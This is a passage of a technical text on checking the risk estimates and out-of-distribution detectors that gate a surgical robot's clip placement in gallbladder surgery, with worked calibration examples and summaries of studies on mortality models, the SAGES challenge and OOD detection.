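A positive value means the model underestimates risk overall. The ratio of observed to predicted injuries makes the same comparison and is easier to read when harm is rare. Either figure can look perfect when large errors in opposite directions cancel out.

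The *calibration slope* measures whether the estimates are spread too widely or too narrowly. It is the b in the straight line that best fits the outcomes on the scale of log-odds:

ln[P(y = 1) / P(y = 0)] = a + b × ln[f / (1 − f)].

The target for the calibration slope b is 1. A slope below 1 means that the estimates are too extreme: too high for high-risk patients and too low for low-risk ones (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019, *Calibration*). The target for the intercept a is 0. If the analyst fixes b at 1, a measures calibration-in-the-large in log-odds. If the analyst fits both together, a no longer has that simple meaning. The slope can equal 1 even when every patient's estimated odds are wrong by the same factor.

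The *Brier score* is the average squared error, and lower is better:

Brier score = mean[(f − y)²].

When a harm is rare, almost any set of low estimates gets a good Brier score, because nearly every patient is uninjured. A model that gave every patient the average risk π would score π × (1 − π), which is about 0.005 for a harm that affects one patient in 200. A Brier score is hard to interpret without this baseline.

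The *expected calibration error* (ECE) sorts the cases into bins by their estimates and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ (n_k / N) × |mean(y) in bin k − mean(f) in bin k|,

where n_k is the number of cases in bin k and N is the total. Analysts often use ten bins of equal width. The first then runs from 0% to 10% and may contain every clip the robot ever proposes, which turns the ECE into calibration-in-the-large without its sign.

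The 4,000 invented patients from earlier, 49 of whom suffered an injury, make a useful test. Models A and B are the same as before. Model C gives the four groups A's risks in reverse order, so patients with dense scarring get the lowest estimate. Model D gives every patient a risk of zero.

| Model | Observed ÷ predicted | Slope | Brier score | ECE, ten equal-width bins | Injuries that pass a 1% gate |
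|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct risks | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.01198 | 0 | 7 |
| B: a quarter of the true risks | 4.0 | 1.0 | 0.01213 | 0.009 | 49 |
| C: A's risks reversed | 1.0 | −1.0 | 0.01240 | 0 | 42 |
| D: zero for everyone | undefined | undefined | 0.01225 | 0.012 | 49 |

The slope doesn't detect B's error, and the ratio doesn't detect C's. The best and worst Brier scores differ by less than 4%, even though one gate stops 42 injuries and two others stop none. C's ECE is zero because of how the patients were binned. It rises to 0.0175 when each group has its own bin, so bins with equal numbers of patients make more sense when harm is rare.

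Calibration thresholds from more common diseases don't help here. Alabi, Akinpeloye and colleagues (2025), in *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models*, a review of chronic-disease models, found that decisions improved only when recalibration kept the ECE at or below 0.03. Model D would easily meet that threshold. A developer of a gate should also report the injury rate among the cases the gate lets through, a cruder measure, because those patients get the clip.

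A graph of observed against predicted risk would show more than any of these numbers, but Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the event and 200 without. At an injury rate of 0.5%, reaching 200 injuries takes about 40,000 operations. With less data, they consider it defensible to report only the intercept and slope. They advise against the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, a common significance test for calibration, because its p-value doesn't indicate the size or direction of the error.

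### A mortality model in Seoul and Chengdu

*Development and Validation of a Mixture-of-Experts–Based Model* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest recent case of a model that ranks patients well by risk but gives bad probabilities. The study used records of 173,990 operations under general anaesthesia from two databases, INSPIRE (Seoul National University Hospital) and HUAXI (West China Hospital, Chengdu). The model uses preoperative information and readings taken during the operation to predict death before discharge. The researchers trained one version on each database and tested both versions on both.

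| Trained on | Tested on | Deaths / operations | AUROC | Slope | Intercept | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INSPIRE | INSPIRE | 128 / 19,743 | 0.937 | 0.35 | −4.06 | 0.045 | 0.054 |
| INSPIRE | HUAXI | 53 / 14,749 | 0.878 | 0.28 | −4.63 | 0.048 | 0.063 |
| HUAXI | HUAXI | 53 / 14,749 | 0.907 | 0.40 | −4.11 | 0.035 | 0.048 |
| HUAXI | INSPIRE | 128 / 19,743 | 0.908 | 0.49 | −3.85 | 0.044 | 0.067 |

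Discrimination remained good across countries, with AUROCs of 0.908 and 0.878, but the calibration slopes of 0.49 and 0.28 were far from 1. Distribution shift does not explain all of this miscalibration, because the slopes were already 0.35 and 0.40 on held-out patients from the hospitals that supplied the training data. The Chengdu version also had a better slope in Seoul than in Chengdu.

With the INSPIRE version's home figures in the equation for the slope, an estimated risk of 50% for a patient corresponds to an actual risk of about 1.7%, and an estimate of 1% to about 0.34%. Below roughly 0.2%, the model underestimates risk instead, and an estimate of 0.01% corresponds to about 0.07%. The fitted line is only a rough guide for these low estimates, where there are few deaths, but a gate opens when the estimate is low.

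The model's Brier scores on data from home hospitals were 0.045 and 0.035. Giving every patient the average risk would have scored about 0.006 and 0.004, so the model did seven to ten times worse by this measure. The ECE of 0.054 means that predicted risks differed from observed rates by an average of 5.4 percentage points, for a harm with a rate of 0.65%.

Some of the error probably comes from training. Huang and colleagues used a weighted loss, which counts each death more heavily so that the model doesn't ignore a rare outcome. This inflates the estimates, much as adding extra injuries to the training set does. In an ideal model, the weighting would shift every patient's log-odds by the same amount and leave the slope unchanged, so the rest of the error may well come from overfitting, which Van Calster and colleagues give as a common cause of extreme estimates. In practice, though, the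 shift may not be uniform. *Foot Posture Outweighs Habitual Footwear in Discriminating Concurrent Lower-Limb Pain in Children*, a non-surgical study, gives weighted training as the reason its estimates stayed too extreme at the upper end even after correction. Huang and colleagues also used AUROC, not calibration, to decide when to stop training.

They conclude that the model needs local recalibration and prospective testing before clinical use. Their thresholds support this. The Seoul version needed a threshold of 34% to catch about 80% of deaths at its own hospital, while the Chengdu version needed 2.5% at its own. A hospital that used one version's threshold with the other would flag a very different set of patients.

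### Long stays after aortic repair

A second model has the opposite pattern, with good calibration at the hospital where it was trained and a large, almost uniform error elsewhere. In *A clinical-deep learning model for prolonged length of stay following endovascular aortic repair*, Hu, Bai and colleagues (2026) predicted which patients would stay in hospital more than 12 days after surgeons lined a swollen aorta with a graft delivered through the blood vessels. They trained the model on the records of 556 patients at one hospital in Guangxi, China, and tested it on the records of 232 at another. At the first hospital, the calibration intercept was 0.005 and the slope was 1.007. At the second, the AUROC fell only from 0.971 to 0.958 and the slope was 0.859, with a confidence interval of 0.634 to 1.085 that includes 1, but the intercept rose to 1.633.

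For a patient with an estimate of 10%, the log-odds are ln(0.1 / 0.9) = −2.20. With a slope of 1, the corrected risk is

1 / (1 + e^(2.20 − 1.633)) ≈ 36%.

If Hu and colleagues fitted the slope and intercept together, the calculation should also include the slope of 0.859, which gives about 44%. Either way, a patient rated low-risk by the model had a considerable chance of a long stay.

The AUROC hardly changed between the two hospitals, but a fixed cut-off performed much worse at the second. Hu and colleagues chose a cut-off of 30% at the first hospital, where it caught 91.2% of the stays longer than 12 days. At the second hospital it caught 73.2%. Among patients below the cut-off, the share who stayed more than 12 days rose from 2.4% to 13.1%.

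Long stays were more common at the second hospital, at 35.3% against 20.5%. If that were a pure label shift, Bayes' rule would put the intercept at about 0.75, less than half the reported figure. Patients with similar findings evidently stayed longer there, which Hu and colleagues attribute to care pathways, discharge policies or referral patterns. The definition of the outcome made the miscalibration worse, because the median stay at the second hospital was exactly 12 days and one more day could move many patients past the cutoff. A duct injury depends less on hospital routine, so one shouldn't expect a surgical gate to be off by the same amount.

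Differences between scanners might also have contributed, since part of the model takes CT images as input and the hospitals used scanners from two manufacturers. Nobody can check this, because the researchers didn't record which scanner was used for each patient.

### The SAGES challenge: experts' doubts, without patients' outcomes

The largest public test of software on the operation in the running example comes from a competition run by SAGES, the Society of American Gastrointestinal and Endoscopic Surgeons. The competition covered the *critical view of safety*, a check that surgeons should complete before clipping anything. Exactly two structures must enter the gallbladder, the tissue around them must be clear of fat and fibrous strands, and the lower third of the gallbladder must be separated from the liver.

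*The SAGES Critical View of Safety Challenge* (Alapatt, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition whose organisers collected 1,419 donated videos over three years and kept 1,000, from 54 institutions in 24 countries. Each is a 90-second extract that ends when the surgeon starts clipping. Three experts from a panel of 20 judged each extract, marking every criterion as met or not at five-second intervals and rating their own confidence. Thirteen teams trained software on 700 extracts, and the organisers tested it on the other 300, which the teams never saw.

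The first contest scored classification by mean average precision, which measures how well the software picks out the frames where most of the experts judged a criterion to be met. The second scored the software's uncertainty estimates with a Brier score, and the third scored robustness. The baseline, LG-DG, is an existing method that the organisers retrained.

| Team | Classification (higher is better) | Uncertainty (lower is better) | Robustness (higher is better) |
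|---|---|---|---|
| Farm | 69.09 | 0.058 | 57.71 |
| theator | 68.87 | 0.022 | 58.11 |
| SDS-HD | 68.80 | 0.024 | 59.06 |
| mmll | 64.26 | 0.044 | 56.33 |
| TUE-VCA | 62.89 | 0.052 | 53.13 |
| Pandas | 61.50 | 0.023 | 51.66 |
| *LG-DG (baseline)* | 59.05 | 0.124 | 50.62 |
| FightTumor | 54.78 | 0.102 | 42.83 |
| Caresyntax | 53.27 | 0.086 | 49.24 |
| SRV-WEISS | 48.91 | 0.033 | 40.89 |
| IRCV-URV | 46.98 | 0.101 | 41.38 |
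| Transformers | 20.03 | 0.038 | 18.01 |
| CVS HUST | 16.01 | 0.043 | 11.65 |
| HFUT-MedIA | 14.29 | 0.134 | 13.65 |

Teams that classified well were also robust, with a rank correlation of 0.96 between the two contests. The rank correlation between classification and uncertainty was only 0.38. Farm came first in classification but ninth in uncertainty, while CVS HUST came next to last in classification but sixth in uncertainty.

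The second contest used an unusual target. For each frame and criterion, the correct answer was

target = (1/3) × Σ [0.5 + (l − 0.5) × c],

where the sum runs over the three experts, l is 1 if the expert considers the criterion met and 0 if not, and c is that expert's confidence from 0 to 1. Suppose all three experts say that a criterion isn't met, each with a confidence of 0.58, the average in the test set. The target is then 0.21, and software with a perfect score would answer 21% although nobody on the panel thought the criterion was met. The number expresses how much the experts doubted and disagreed. Nothing in it depends on whether a patient's bile duct was injured, so theator's 0.022 can't support a claim that an injury risk of 0.68% is correct. It also can't sit beside Huang and colleagues' Brier scores, because those compare estimates with deaths.

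A program could also do fairly well in this contest by answering 50% every time. Based on the average and spread of the experts' confidence in the test set, its error would have been about 0.10 or lower, better than the baseline's 0.124. Some of the winner's 82% reduction in error may therefore have come simply from avoiding extreme answers.

On the competition's web page, SAGES describes the robustness contest as a test of how well models handle a shift to "unseen" data. The organisers calculated the classification score separately on ten variations of the test set, grouped by features such as device, country, robotic surgery and special imaging. They dropped the worst score and used the lowest of the rest. This protects the ranking from a fluke, but a safety check should start with the worst result. The test data also weren't unseen in the sense needed to check a model for a new hospital.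 The same eight device makers appear in the training and test videos, although the maker is unknown for 114 of the 300 test videos, and the training videos cover 23 of the 24 countries.

The organisers also excluded operations in which the surgeon changed strategy because conditions were unsafe, for example by switching to open surgery or removing only part of the gallbladder. This removed many of the most informative cases, because a robot's proposal to clip would be most dangerous for these patients. The competition therefore did not test how the software would judge them. According to SAGES, the 2025 edition added contests on outlining the anatomy and on computing efficiency.

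Xiang, Yu and Xu (2026), in *When accuracy hides risk*, used the same videos to show that an acceptable average error rate can hide a high rate in one group. They set a threshold so that software would wrongly confirm the critical view in at most 10% of the videos where it was lacking. Of the 300 test videos, 39 were disputed, meaning that one expert considered the view sufficient but most of the panel did not. The software wrongly confirmed 8 of those 39, or 21%. A stricter threshold, which controlled the disputed group separately, cut this to 2, but the software then confirmed only 10% of the good views in time instead of 35%. On the training videos, the stricter rule also worked for device makers and countries that Xiang and colleagues had left out when setting it, which is closer to the hold-out test needed for a new hospital or camera.

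### Recalibrating with local data

When a model ranks patients well but gets the probabilities wrong, a hospital can correct them with its own outcomes. The smallest correction adds a constant to the log-odds. For the aortic model at the second hospital, that constant would be about 1.633. A fuller one also changes the slope:

corrected f = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b × ln[f / (1 − f)])).

Estimating a and b from local patients would fix most of the problems with Huang and colleagues' estimates without changing the AUROC. The hospital can also refit the whole model, which Bedford and colleagues describe as the most extensive option in the same range.

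Guessing the correction from the local injury rate is risky. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model for blocked coronary arteries, trained at centres where 31% of patients had the disease and tested in Innsbruck, where 44% did. Its estimates in Innsbruck were too high, with an intercept of −1.04 and a slope of 0.63, even though the higher rate would suggest they'd be too low. Adjusting for that rate would therefore have made them worse. Refitting the model on the Innsbruck patients improved the calibration.

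Hu and colleagues did not correct their model on the second hospital's patients, because they wanted a fair test of the original and because a correction made for one hospital might not suit a third. These are good reasons to publish the uncorrected result, but not to use the uncorrected model. A hospital can correct the model on one set of local patients and then test it on later ones. Hu and colleagues plan to collect data from 50 to 100 consecutive patients at each new site for this purpose. With about a third of patients staying long, 100 patients would provide about 35 long stays. A hundred clips with a 0.68% risk of injury would provide, on average, fewer than one injury.

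Even a big hospital may have too little data to correct the model's estimates precisely. Suppose it collects 2,000 clips, each with an estimated risk of 0.68%. The model predicts about 14 injuries and the hospital finds 24. Using the observed rate would raise the estimate to 1.2%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.8% to 1.8%, so after 2,000 operations the hospital still can't be sure whether the risk for these clips is above or below the 1% threshold.

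This kind of correction can't separate patients with the same estimate, however much local data is used to fit it. The corrected estimate depends only on the old one, so two patients who both had 0.68% before will have equal estimates afterwards. A single correction therefore couldn't separate the referral centre's patients with the variant duct from the rest. Refitting the model on the same inputs wouldn't either, because only a new input, such as the X-ray of the bile ducts, distinguishes them.

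### How many uneventful cases a low risk needs

Developers may want to point to a run of operations without an injury. The length of the run determines how much it proves. If the true risk is p and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no injury in n cases is (1 − p)^n. To rule out a risk of p or more with 95% confidence, that chance has to be 5% or less:

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p.

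This is the *rule of three*. Supporting a risk below 1% takes about 300 cases without an injury, and supporting a risk below 0.1% takes about 3,000, or roughly 4,700 if one injury occurs. Xiang and colleagues use the same inequality, at 90% confidence, to find the smallest group that their method can protect. For an error rate of 10% they need 22 videos, so an older public dataset with 20 disputed cases is slightly too small.

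A claim about risk has to be tested on the kind of cases it covers. If 3,000 gallbladder removals result in no injuries, and 5% of the patients had the variant junction, the data support an average risk below 0.1% for that mix of patients. But only 150 of them had the variant, and 3 / 150 is 2%, so the data can't rule out any risk below 2% for that group. The table gives the number of operations a team would have to collect to find enough patients with a particular anatomy, assuming that none of those patients is injured.

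| Share of patients with the anatomy | Operations to support a risk below 1% | Operations to support a risk below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6,000 | 60,000 |
| 1% | 30,000 | 300,000 |
| 0.1% | 300,000 | 3,000,000 |

A hospital that removes 500 gallbladders a year would need 120 years to reach the 60,000. Pooling hospitals takes less time but mixes cameras, instruments and surgeons. If the claim concerns one new camera, only operations done with that camera count. The rule also assumes that every injury is recorded, so patients lost to follow-up can't be counted as uneventful cases.

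Finding a serious danger takes far fewer patients than establishing a very low risk. If the variant carries a 6% risk, a series of 50 patients with it has about a 95% chance of including at least one injury. A team can look for such patients in recorded operations before the robot clips anything. If it finds 40 and none was injured, the rule only bounds their risk at about 7%, and an estimate of 0.68% for the next one still assumes that the variant makes no difference.

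## Detecting scenes and proposals unlike the training data

Testing calibration takes hundreds or thousands of finished operations, but a gate has to decide about a single clip within seconds. Nobody can work out in that time whether 0.68% is the right figure for this patient, though the system can check whether the training data contained similar cases. An *OOD detector* scores how unlike the training data an input is and flags the input if the score exceeds a threshold. Developers fit most detectors to data, but the first checks to build need no learning.

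### Checks against a list

The robot's software can read the identity of the attached instrument, the camera's settings and its own version numbers. The hospital record gives the procedure and the patient's age and history. A short program can compare all of these with a list of the conditions that the training and test data covered, as in this invented example:

| Item | On the list | Today's operation |
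|---|---|---|
| Camera | Make A, firmware 4.1 or 4.2 | Make A, firmware 4.2 |
| Clip applier | Type 1 or 2, under 50 uses | Type 2, 31 uses |
| Labelling network | Version 3.0 | Version 3.1 |
| Procedure | Planned gallbladder removal | Planned gallbladder removal |
| Patient | Adult, no earlier upper abdominal surgery | Adult, earlier surgery not recorded |

This operation fails both because an update has changed the labelling network and because nobody recorded whether the patient has had earlier surgery. A missing entry has to count as a failure, or the operations with the worst records would pass most easily. Missing entries, such as the device makers in the SAGES videos, are also common.

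Engineers of aircraft and self-driving cars call the conditions a system is designed for its *operational design domain*. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) describes checking these conditions either from metadata, as here, or from simple image properties such as brightness and contrast.

A list works best for changes to equipment and software. In the test by Kitaguchi and colleagues, slightly different forceps tips lowered the network's accuracy. An image-based detector could easily miss that difference, but checking the instrument's model number against the list would catch it. A list also catches procedures or patient groups missing from the training data, such as children, if the record is correct.

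Developers can also estimate what share of out-of-scope use a simple check will catch. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) gives the example of a car component built for use in Germany. If half of all out-of-scope use happens abroad and a location check catches 99% of that half, the check catches 0.5 × 0.99 = 49.5% of all out-of-scope use. Developers can't calculate this share for a learned detector, because nobody has a representative sample of unfamiliar inputs. They can still measure how often the detector flags familiar inputs and compare it with other detectors on chosen datasets.

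A list would miss many of the shifts described earlier. The variant duct junction isn't in the hospital record. Smoke, blood and a stretched cable don't change an instrument's identity. If a hospital starts taking more emergencies and the list allows emergencies, every patient passes even though the case mix has changed. A camera and a clip applier may each appear in thousands of training operations but never together. A better list would store the number of training cases that match the whole combination, because three matching patients would satisfy a yes-or-no check but provide hardly any evidence.

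### Distances between network features

A neural network converts an image into a long list of numbers, called *features*, before it produces its answer. Images that the network treats alike have similar features, so a detector can measure how far a new image's features are from those of the training images. Sinha and colleagues explain that detectors often use features because distances between raw images are hard to model.

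The *Mahalanobis distance* takes account of how features vary together. A developer passes every training image through the network, records its features φ(x), and calculates their mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. The matrix holds the spread of each feature and the strength of the relationship between each pair. For a new image, the detector computes

d(x) = √[(φ(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ)]

and flags the image if d is above a cut-off.

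Suppose one feature tracks the apparent width of the duct and another the apparent width of the clip applier's jaws. Both widths grow as the camera moves closer, so their correlation across the training images is 0.9. After standardising each feature to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the formula for a point (a, b) becomes

d² = (a² − 1.8ab + b²) / 0.19.

At (2, 2), d² = (4 − 7.2 + 4) / 0.19 = 4.2, so the distance is about 2.1. At (2, −2), d² = (4 + 7.2 + 4) / 0.19 = 80, so the distance is about 8.9. Each width is two standard deviations from its average in both images, so the two points have the same Euclidean distance from the mean. The image at (2, 2) is a close-up, and if the features are normally distributed, about 12% of training images are further from the mean by the first measure, d. The image at (2, −2) shows a wide duct beside jaws that look small, which the camera's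 position can't explain. The "cystic duct" might be the common bile duct, which is usually wider.

Real features seldom have such clear meanings. Also, a covariance matrix for 1,000 features has about 500,000 separate entries, too many to estimate well from a few hundred images. Measuring distance from a single mean can also miss unusual images. Suppose a feature is centred on −3 in the half of the training images taken with one make of camera, and on 3 in the half taken with another. A new image with a value of 0 is at the mean, so its distance is zero, although hardly any training images resemble it.

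*Nearest-neighbour distance* avoids this problem by comparing the new image with individual training images:

d_k(x) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x_(k))‖,

where x_(k) is the k-th closest training image. With k = 10, an image needs ten fairly close neighbours to get a low score, so one freak image in the training set can't make another like it look familiar. The image halfway between the two cameras now gets a high score. The price is that the robot must store the features of all the training images and search them during the operation. The plain distance also ignores correlations, so it would treat the close-up and the suspiciously wide duct much the same if neighbours were equally scarce.

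### Output scores and reconstruction error

Other detectors use the network's final output. A labelling network gives each class c, such as "cystic duct" or "artery", a raw score z_c, and the *softmax* function turns these scores into probabilities:

p_c = e^(z_c) / Σ_j e^(z_j).

The softmax detector flags an image if its largest probability is low. The *energy* detector works on the raw scores,

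E(x) = −ln Σ_j e^(z_j),

and flags an image if E is high. Take two images with raw scores of (6, 0, 0) and (2, −4, −4). The gaps between the scores are the same, so softmax gives the first class 99.5% in both cases. The energies are −6.0 and −2.0, so only the energy detector can separate the two images.

Using the softmax detector on the risk model itself would be a mistake. An injury risk of 0.68% means a 99.32% probability of no injury, and the detector takes the larger probability as its score. Every proposal that passes a 1% gate therefore scores above 99%, so a check that flags scores below 90% could never stop a clip that the gate would release. The developer has to apply the detector to the labelling network instead. It can still fail there, because ReLU networks can become more confident far from their training data, as Hein and colleagues proved.

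A reconstruction detector uses an *autoencoder*, a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from it. After training on ordinary operations, it should rebuild ordinary scenes well and strange ones badly. The score is the squared difference between the image and its reconstruction x̂, summed over the pixels:

r(x) = Σ_i (x_i − x̂_i)².

A related method uses a generative model, which estimates how probable the whole image is under the training distribution, and flags improbable images.

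### MahaAD in robotic eye surgery

*Unsupervised out-of-distribution detection for safer robotically guided retinal microsurgery* (Jungo, Doorenbos and colleagues, 2023) compares several such detectors on data from pig eyes. The robot in the study holds an injection needle with a built-in probe for optical coherence tomography (OCT), which uses light to measure depth in tissue. A neural network uses the probe's signal to estimate the distance from the needle to the inner surface of the retina, and a wrong estimate could lead the robot to injure the eye.

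The researchers recorded trials on four pig eyes outside the body, with about 900,000 depth scans per eye. They used three eyes for training and validation and kept the fourth for evaluation. Each image consists of ten consecutive depth scans. To train the distance network, they marked the retina's surface by hand in 14,700 images.

Their preferred detector, MahaAD, needed only 334 images, chosen by hand because the retina was clearly identifiable. It passes each image through a network already trained on ordinary photographs and takes the average features at nine successive stages. At each stage k it calculates the Mahalanobis distance d_k from the training images, and then it adds the nine distances:

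s(x) = d₁(x) + d₂(x) + … + d₉(x).

Early stages respond to simple properties such as edges, and later ones to larger patterns. MahaAD needs no examples of bad images, but one of the detectors it was compared with was supervised, trained on good images and artificially corrupted ones. The team tested the detectors on eight corruptions, four of which were in the supervised detector's training data.

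| Corruption | What the researchers did | Used to train the supervised detector |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Added random noise | Yes |
| Smoothing | Blurred the image | Yes |
| Intensity | Made it brighter or darker | Yes |
| Shift | Moved some depth scans by 25 to 100 pixels | Yes |
| Contrast | Raised or lowered the contrast | No |
| Stripes | Replaced one or two depth scans with a constant | No |
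| Rectangle | Covered part of the image with a uniform block | No |
| Zoom | Magnified each depth scan 1.5 to 1.75 times | No |

At 3.7 micrometres per pixel, the shifts alone moved the apparent retina by 0.09 to 0.37 mm.

The team also tested four other competing detectors. One applied the Mahalanobis distance to the raw signal instead of network features. Another was Glow, a generative model. The third used the distance network's own uncertainty, and the fourth used the signal-to-noise ratio. As a baseline, the team measured the distance error without a detector.

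In the first experiment, the researchers corrupted between 0 and 90% of 2,000 test images, discarded the images that each detector scored as most unusual, and measured the distance error on the rest. With MahaAD, the error stayed almost constant however many images were corrupt. The supervised detector matched it overall but was worse at detecting the four unfamiliar corruptions, especially zoom and rectangle. With the other four detectors, the error was larger than with no detector, because they discarded many good images and kept corrupt ones.

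The second experiment used 258 good images and 258 that were bad in the original recordings. MahaAD again ranked first in both AUROC and average precision, and the supervised detector did much worse. The signal-to-noise ratio did better than before, perhaps because the researchers had picked bad images that were easy to recognise by eye. Glow and the raw-signal version tended to score the good images as more unusual than the bad ones. MahaAD's errors were mostly on borderline images. It missed some bad images with retina-like structures and flagged some good ones in which a deeper layer of the retina was unusually bright.

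The distance result is weaker than it looks because the researchers used the known share of corrupt images to decide how many to discard. If 30% were corrupt, they discarded the 30% with the highest scores. A surgeon's robot wouldn't know this share and would need a fixed cut-off. The researchers also couldn't measure distance errors on the naturally bad images, because nobody could mark the retina's true position in them. The study is good evidence that MahaAD can rank corrupted OCT images from pig eyes, but it doesn't show how many dangerous needle movements the detector would prevent.

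### OpenMIBOOD and laparoscopic images

Two years later, *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) reported a much larger comparison. It tested 24 detectors, including one closely related to MahaAD, on brain scans, video from keyhole surgery and microscope images of tissue. For the surgical part, the team trained a network to recognise ten instruments, or the absence of any, in smoke-free frames from six gallbladder removals at one hospital. The detectors then had to separate other smoke-free frames from three groups of unfamiliar images.

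The table gives AUROC, which here is the probability that a detector rates a random unfamiliar image as more unusual than a random familiar one. "Related surgery" covers gallbladder removals with other instruments, bowel surgery and robotic kidney surgery on pigs. "Unrelated images" show bowel polyps and cataract surgery. The last column averages AUROC for similarly related images across all three kinds of medical data.

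| Detector | Same hospital, with smoke | Related surgery | Unrelated images | Average, all medical data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, several stages | 0.651 | 0.971 | 0.985 | 0.961 |
| ViM (features and energy) | 0.724 | 0.811 | 0.553 | 0.807 |
| Mahalanobis, last stage only | 0.560 | 0.765 | 0.515 | 0.786 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.341 | 0.554 | 0.378 | 0.716 |
| Softmax | 0.320 | 0.502 | 0.325 | 0.532 |
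| Energy | 0.320 | 0.402 | 0.343 | 0.488 |

Detectors that use probabilities or raw output scores do best on everyday photographs, but detectors based on features did better on medical images. There, softmax ranked 17th of the 24 detectors and energy 22nd. ViM, which combines both kinds of information, was the only one to do reasonably well on both types of image, with an average of 0.721 on photographs. Gutbrod and colleagues suggest that medical images vary less and fall into fewer classes, which may make their features easier to separate, but they don't settle on a cause. A developer shouldn't choose a detector for surgery from its ranking on photographs.

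Several of the surgical scores are well below 0.5, so those detectors tended to rate unfamiliar images as more familiar than the hospital's own. For example, when the network labelled something a grasper, its average probability was 79% in the familiar frames but 94% in the robotic kidney operations on pigs, where the instruments were absent from its training data. It seems to have used "grasper" for any instrument that didn't fit another class.

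The winning score of 0.961 should be discounted heavily. The multi-stage Mahalanobis detector weights each stage, and the researchers set those weights using sample images that included unfamiliar ones from the same datasets as the test. MahaAD adds the stages without tuning on such images. In the microscope data, the winning detector was almost perfect when both the cell type and the scanner changed, but much weaker when only the cell type changed. Gutbrod and colleagues conclude that much of its success comes from detecting changes in the equipment. An unusual duct filmed by the usual camera is much more like the case where only the cell type changed.

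Medium smoke was also hard to detect, probably because it was often away from the instruments and the network had learned mainly instrument features. Smoke over a duct would seriously affect a network that labels anatomy, so a detector built on instrument features is a poor check on whether the robot can recognise a duct.

### When unfamiliar is harmless and familiar is dangerous

A reconstruction detector can score a harmless change higher than a dangerous one. Suppose a new lamp makes every pixel in a million-pixel image 0.05 brighter, on a scale from 0 to 1. The autoencoder was trained only on images under the old lighting, so it reconstructs the old brightness, and the summed squared error is 1,000,000 × 0.05² = 2,500. In another image the lighting is normal, but a duct lies slightly out of place, and the autoencoder reconstructs it where ducts usually are. If this gives 2,000 pixels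 an error of 0.3 each, the total is 2,000 × 0.3² = 180. The harmless lamp scores about 14 times as high as the misplaced duct, so any cut-off that catches the duct also stops every operation under the new lamp.

The scene score doesn't depend on what the robot is about to do, so making it more sensitive won't fix this. A misplaced duct may be irrelevant when the robot is moving the camera but critical when it is placing a clip. One solution is to join the scene's features and the proposed action's coordinates into one vector and calculate its Mahalanobis distance from the training data.

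The numbers from the earlier example also apply here. Let the first coordinate be the position of the duct junction and the second the position of the proposed clip, both standardised. Surgeons adjust the clip to the junction, so suppose the two positions had a correlation of 0.9 in past operations. A junction at 2 and a clip at −2 are each ordinary, but surgeons hardly ever combined them, so the pair has a distance of 8.9. A detector that scored only the scene would miss this. Scoring the pair works only if the features record where the junction is.

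Joint scoring would not help with the badly scarred gallbladders described earlier. The archive contains hundreds of clips in scenes that look the same, so the proposal looks familiar.

### Predicting the result of an action on unfamiliar images

A system can test whether the unfamiliar parts of an image change the predicted result of an action, rather than just whether the image is unfamiliar. McAllister, Kahn and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness to Out-of-Distribution Inputs via Task-Aware Generative Uncertainty*, did this with a small robot car that had to avoid collisions indoors. Almost every image is new in a building with different walls and floors, but a different floor colour doesn't make the car crash.

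Their method first compresses the unfamiliar image into a code and uses a generative model to draw several versions of it in the style of the training images. A new corridor might become several versions of the old corridor with the same doors and obstacles. A collision network then receives each version together with the next 16 steering commands and predicts the time to a collision. If the versions differ only in floor colour, the predictions agree. If the model can't tell whether an object is an obstacle, they vary. The car asks for human help when

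μ − βσ < 2 seconds,

where μ is the average predicted time, σ is its standard deviation and β sets the level of caution.

The team trained the system on 53,018 short movements of a real car in one building and tested it on 29,138 recorded in another. The table shows the percentage of crashes averted at three levels of autonomy, assuming that asking for help always prevents a crash.

| Basis for asking for help | Autonomous 50% of the time | 70% | 90% |
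|---|---|---|---|
| Image novelty alone | 23.6 | 13.3 | 7.6 |
| One collision network | 85.3 | 73.9 | 50.7 |
| One collision network plus image novelty | 81.3 | 62.0 | 7.6 |
| One collision network with redrawn images | 87.5 | 76.1 | 50.8 |
| Several collision networks | 89.6 | 81.7 | 65.2 |
| Several collision networks with redrawn images | 91.4 | 83.0 | 64.0 |

Image novelty was worse than chance at deciding when the car should ask for help, since a car that asked at random half the time would avert roughly half the crashes. Adding image novelty to a collision network also made it worse. Redrawing the images helped by at most about two percentage points in these rows, and most of the benefit came from predicting the result of the planned movement and from using several networks.

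I'd be wary of redrawing surgical images in particular, because the step that removes an irrelevant floor colour can also remove relevant anatomy.

 

McAllister and colleagues expect their method to filter out details that varied little in training and replace them with typical ones. The model might therefore redraw a rare duct junction as an ordinary one and predict that a clip there is safe. They also assume that planned actions are always like those in the training data. That is reasonable for a car whose only action is a steering angle, but a surgical robot that generates its own proposals can break the assumption by proposing a single unusual clip.

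### Using failures to detect a relevant shift

Farid, Veer and colleagues (2021), in *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*, ignore the appearance of the input altogether and look at how well the robot performs. During training, they calculate an upper bound B on the robot's expected cost, where 0 is a perfect result and 1 the worst. The bound holds with probability 1 − δ. After n trials in a new setting with an average cost C, the test declares a harmful shift if

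C − √[ln(1/δ′) / 2n] − B > 0.

The square root term allows for bad luck in a small sample of trials, and the probability of a false declaration is at most δ + δ′.

In one experiment, a simulated arm learned to grasp 500 mugs, with B = 0.1. The team then gave it bowls. With δ = 0.01 and δ′ = 0.04, three failures in four attempts are just enough to declare a change, since 0.75 − 0.63 − 0.1 = 0.02, which is above zero. The test detected the change after four bowls in simulation and after three with a real arm.

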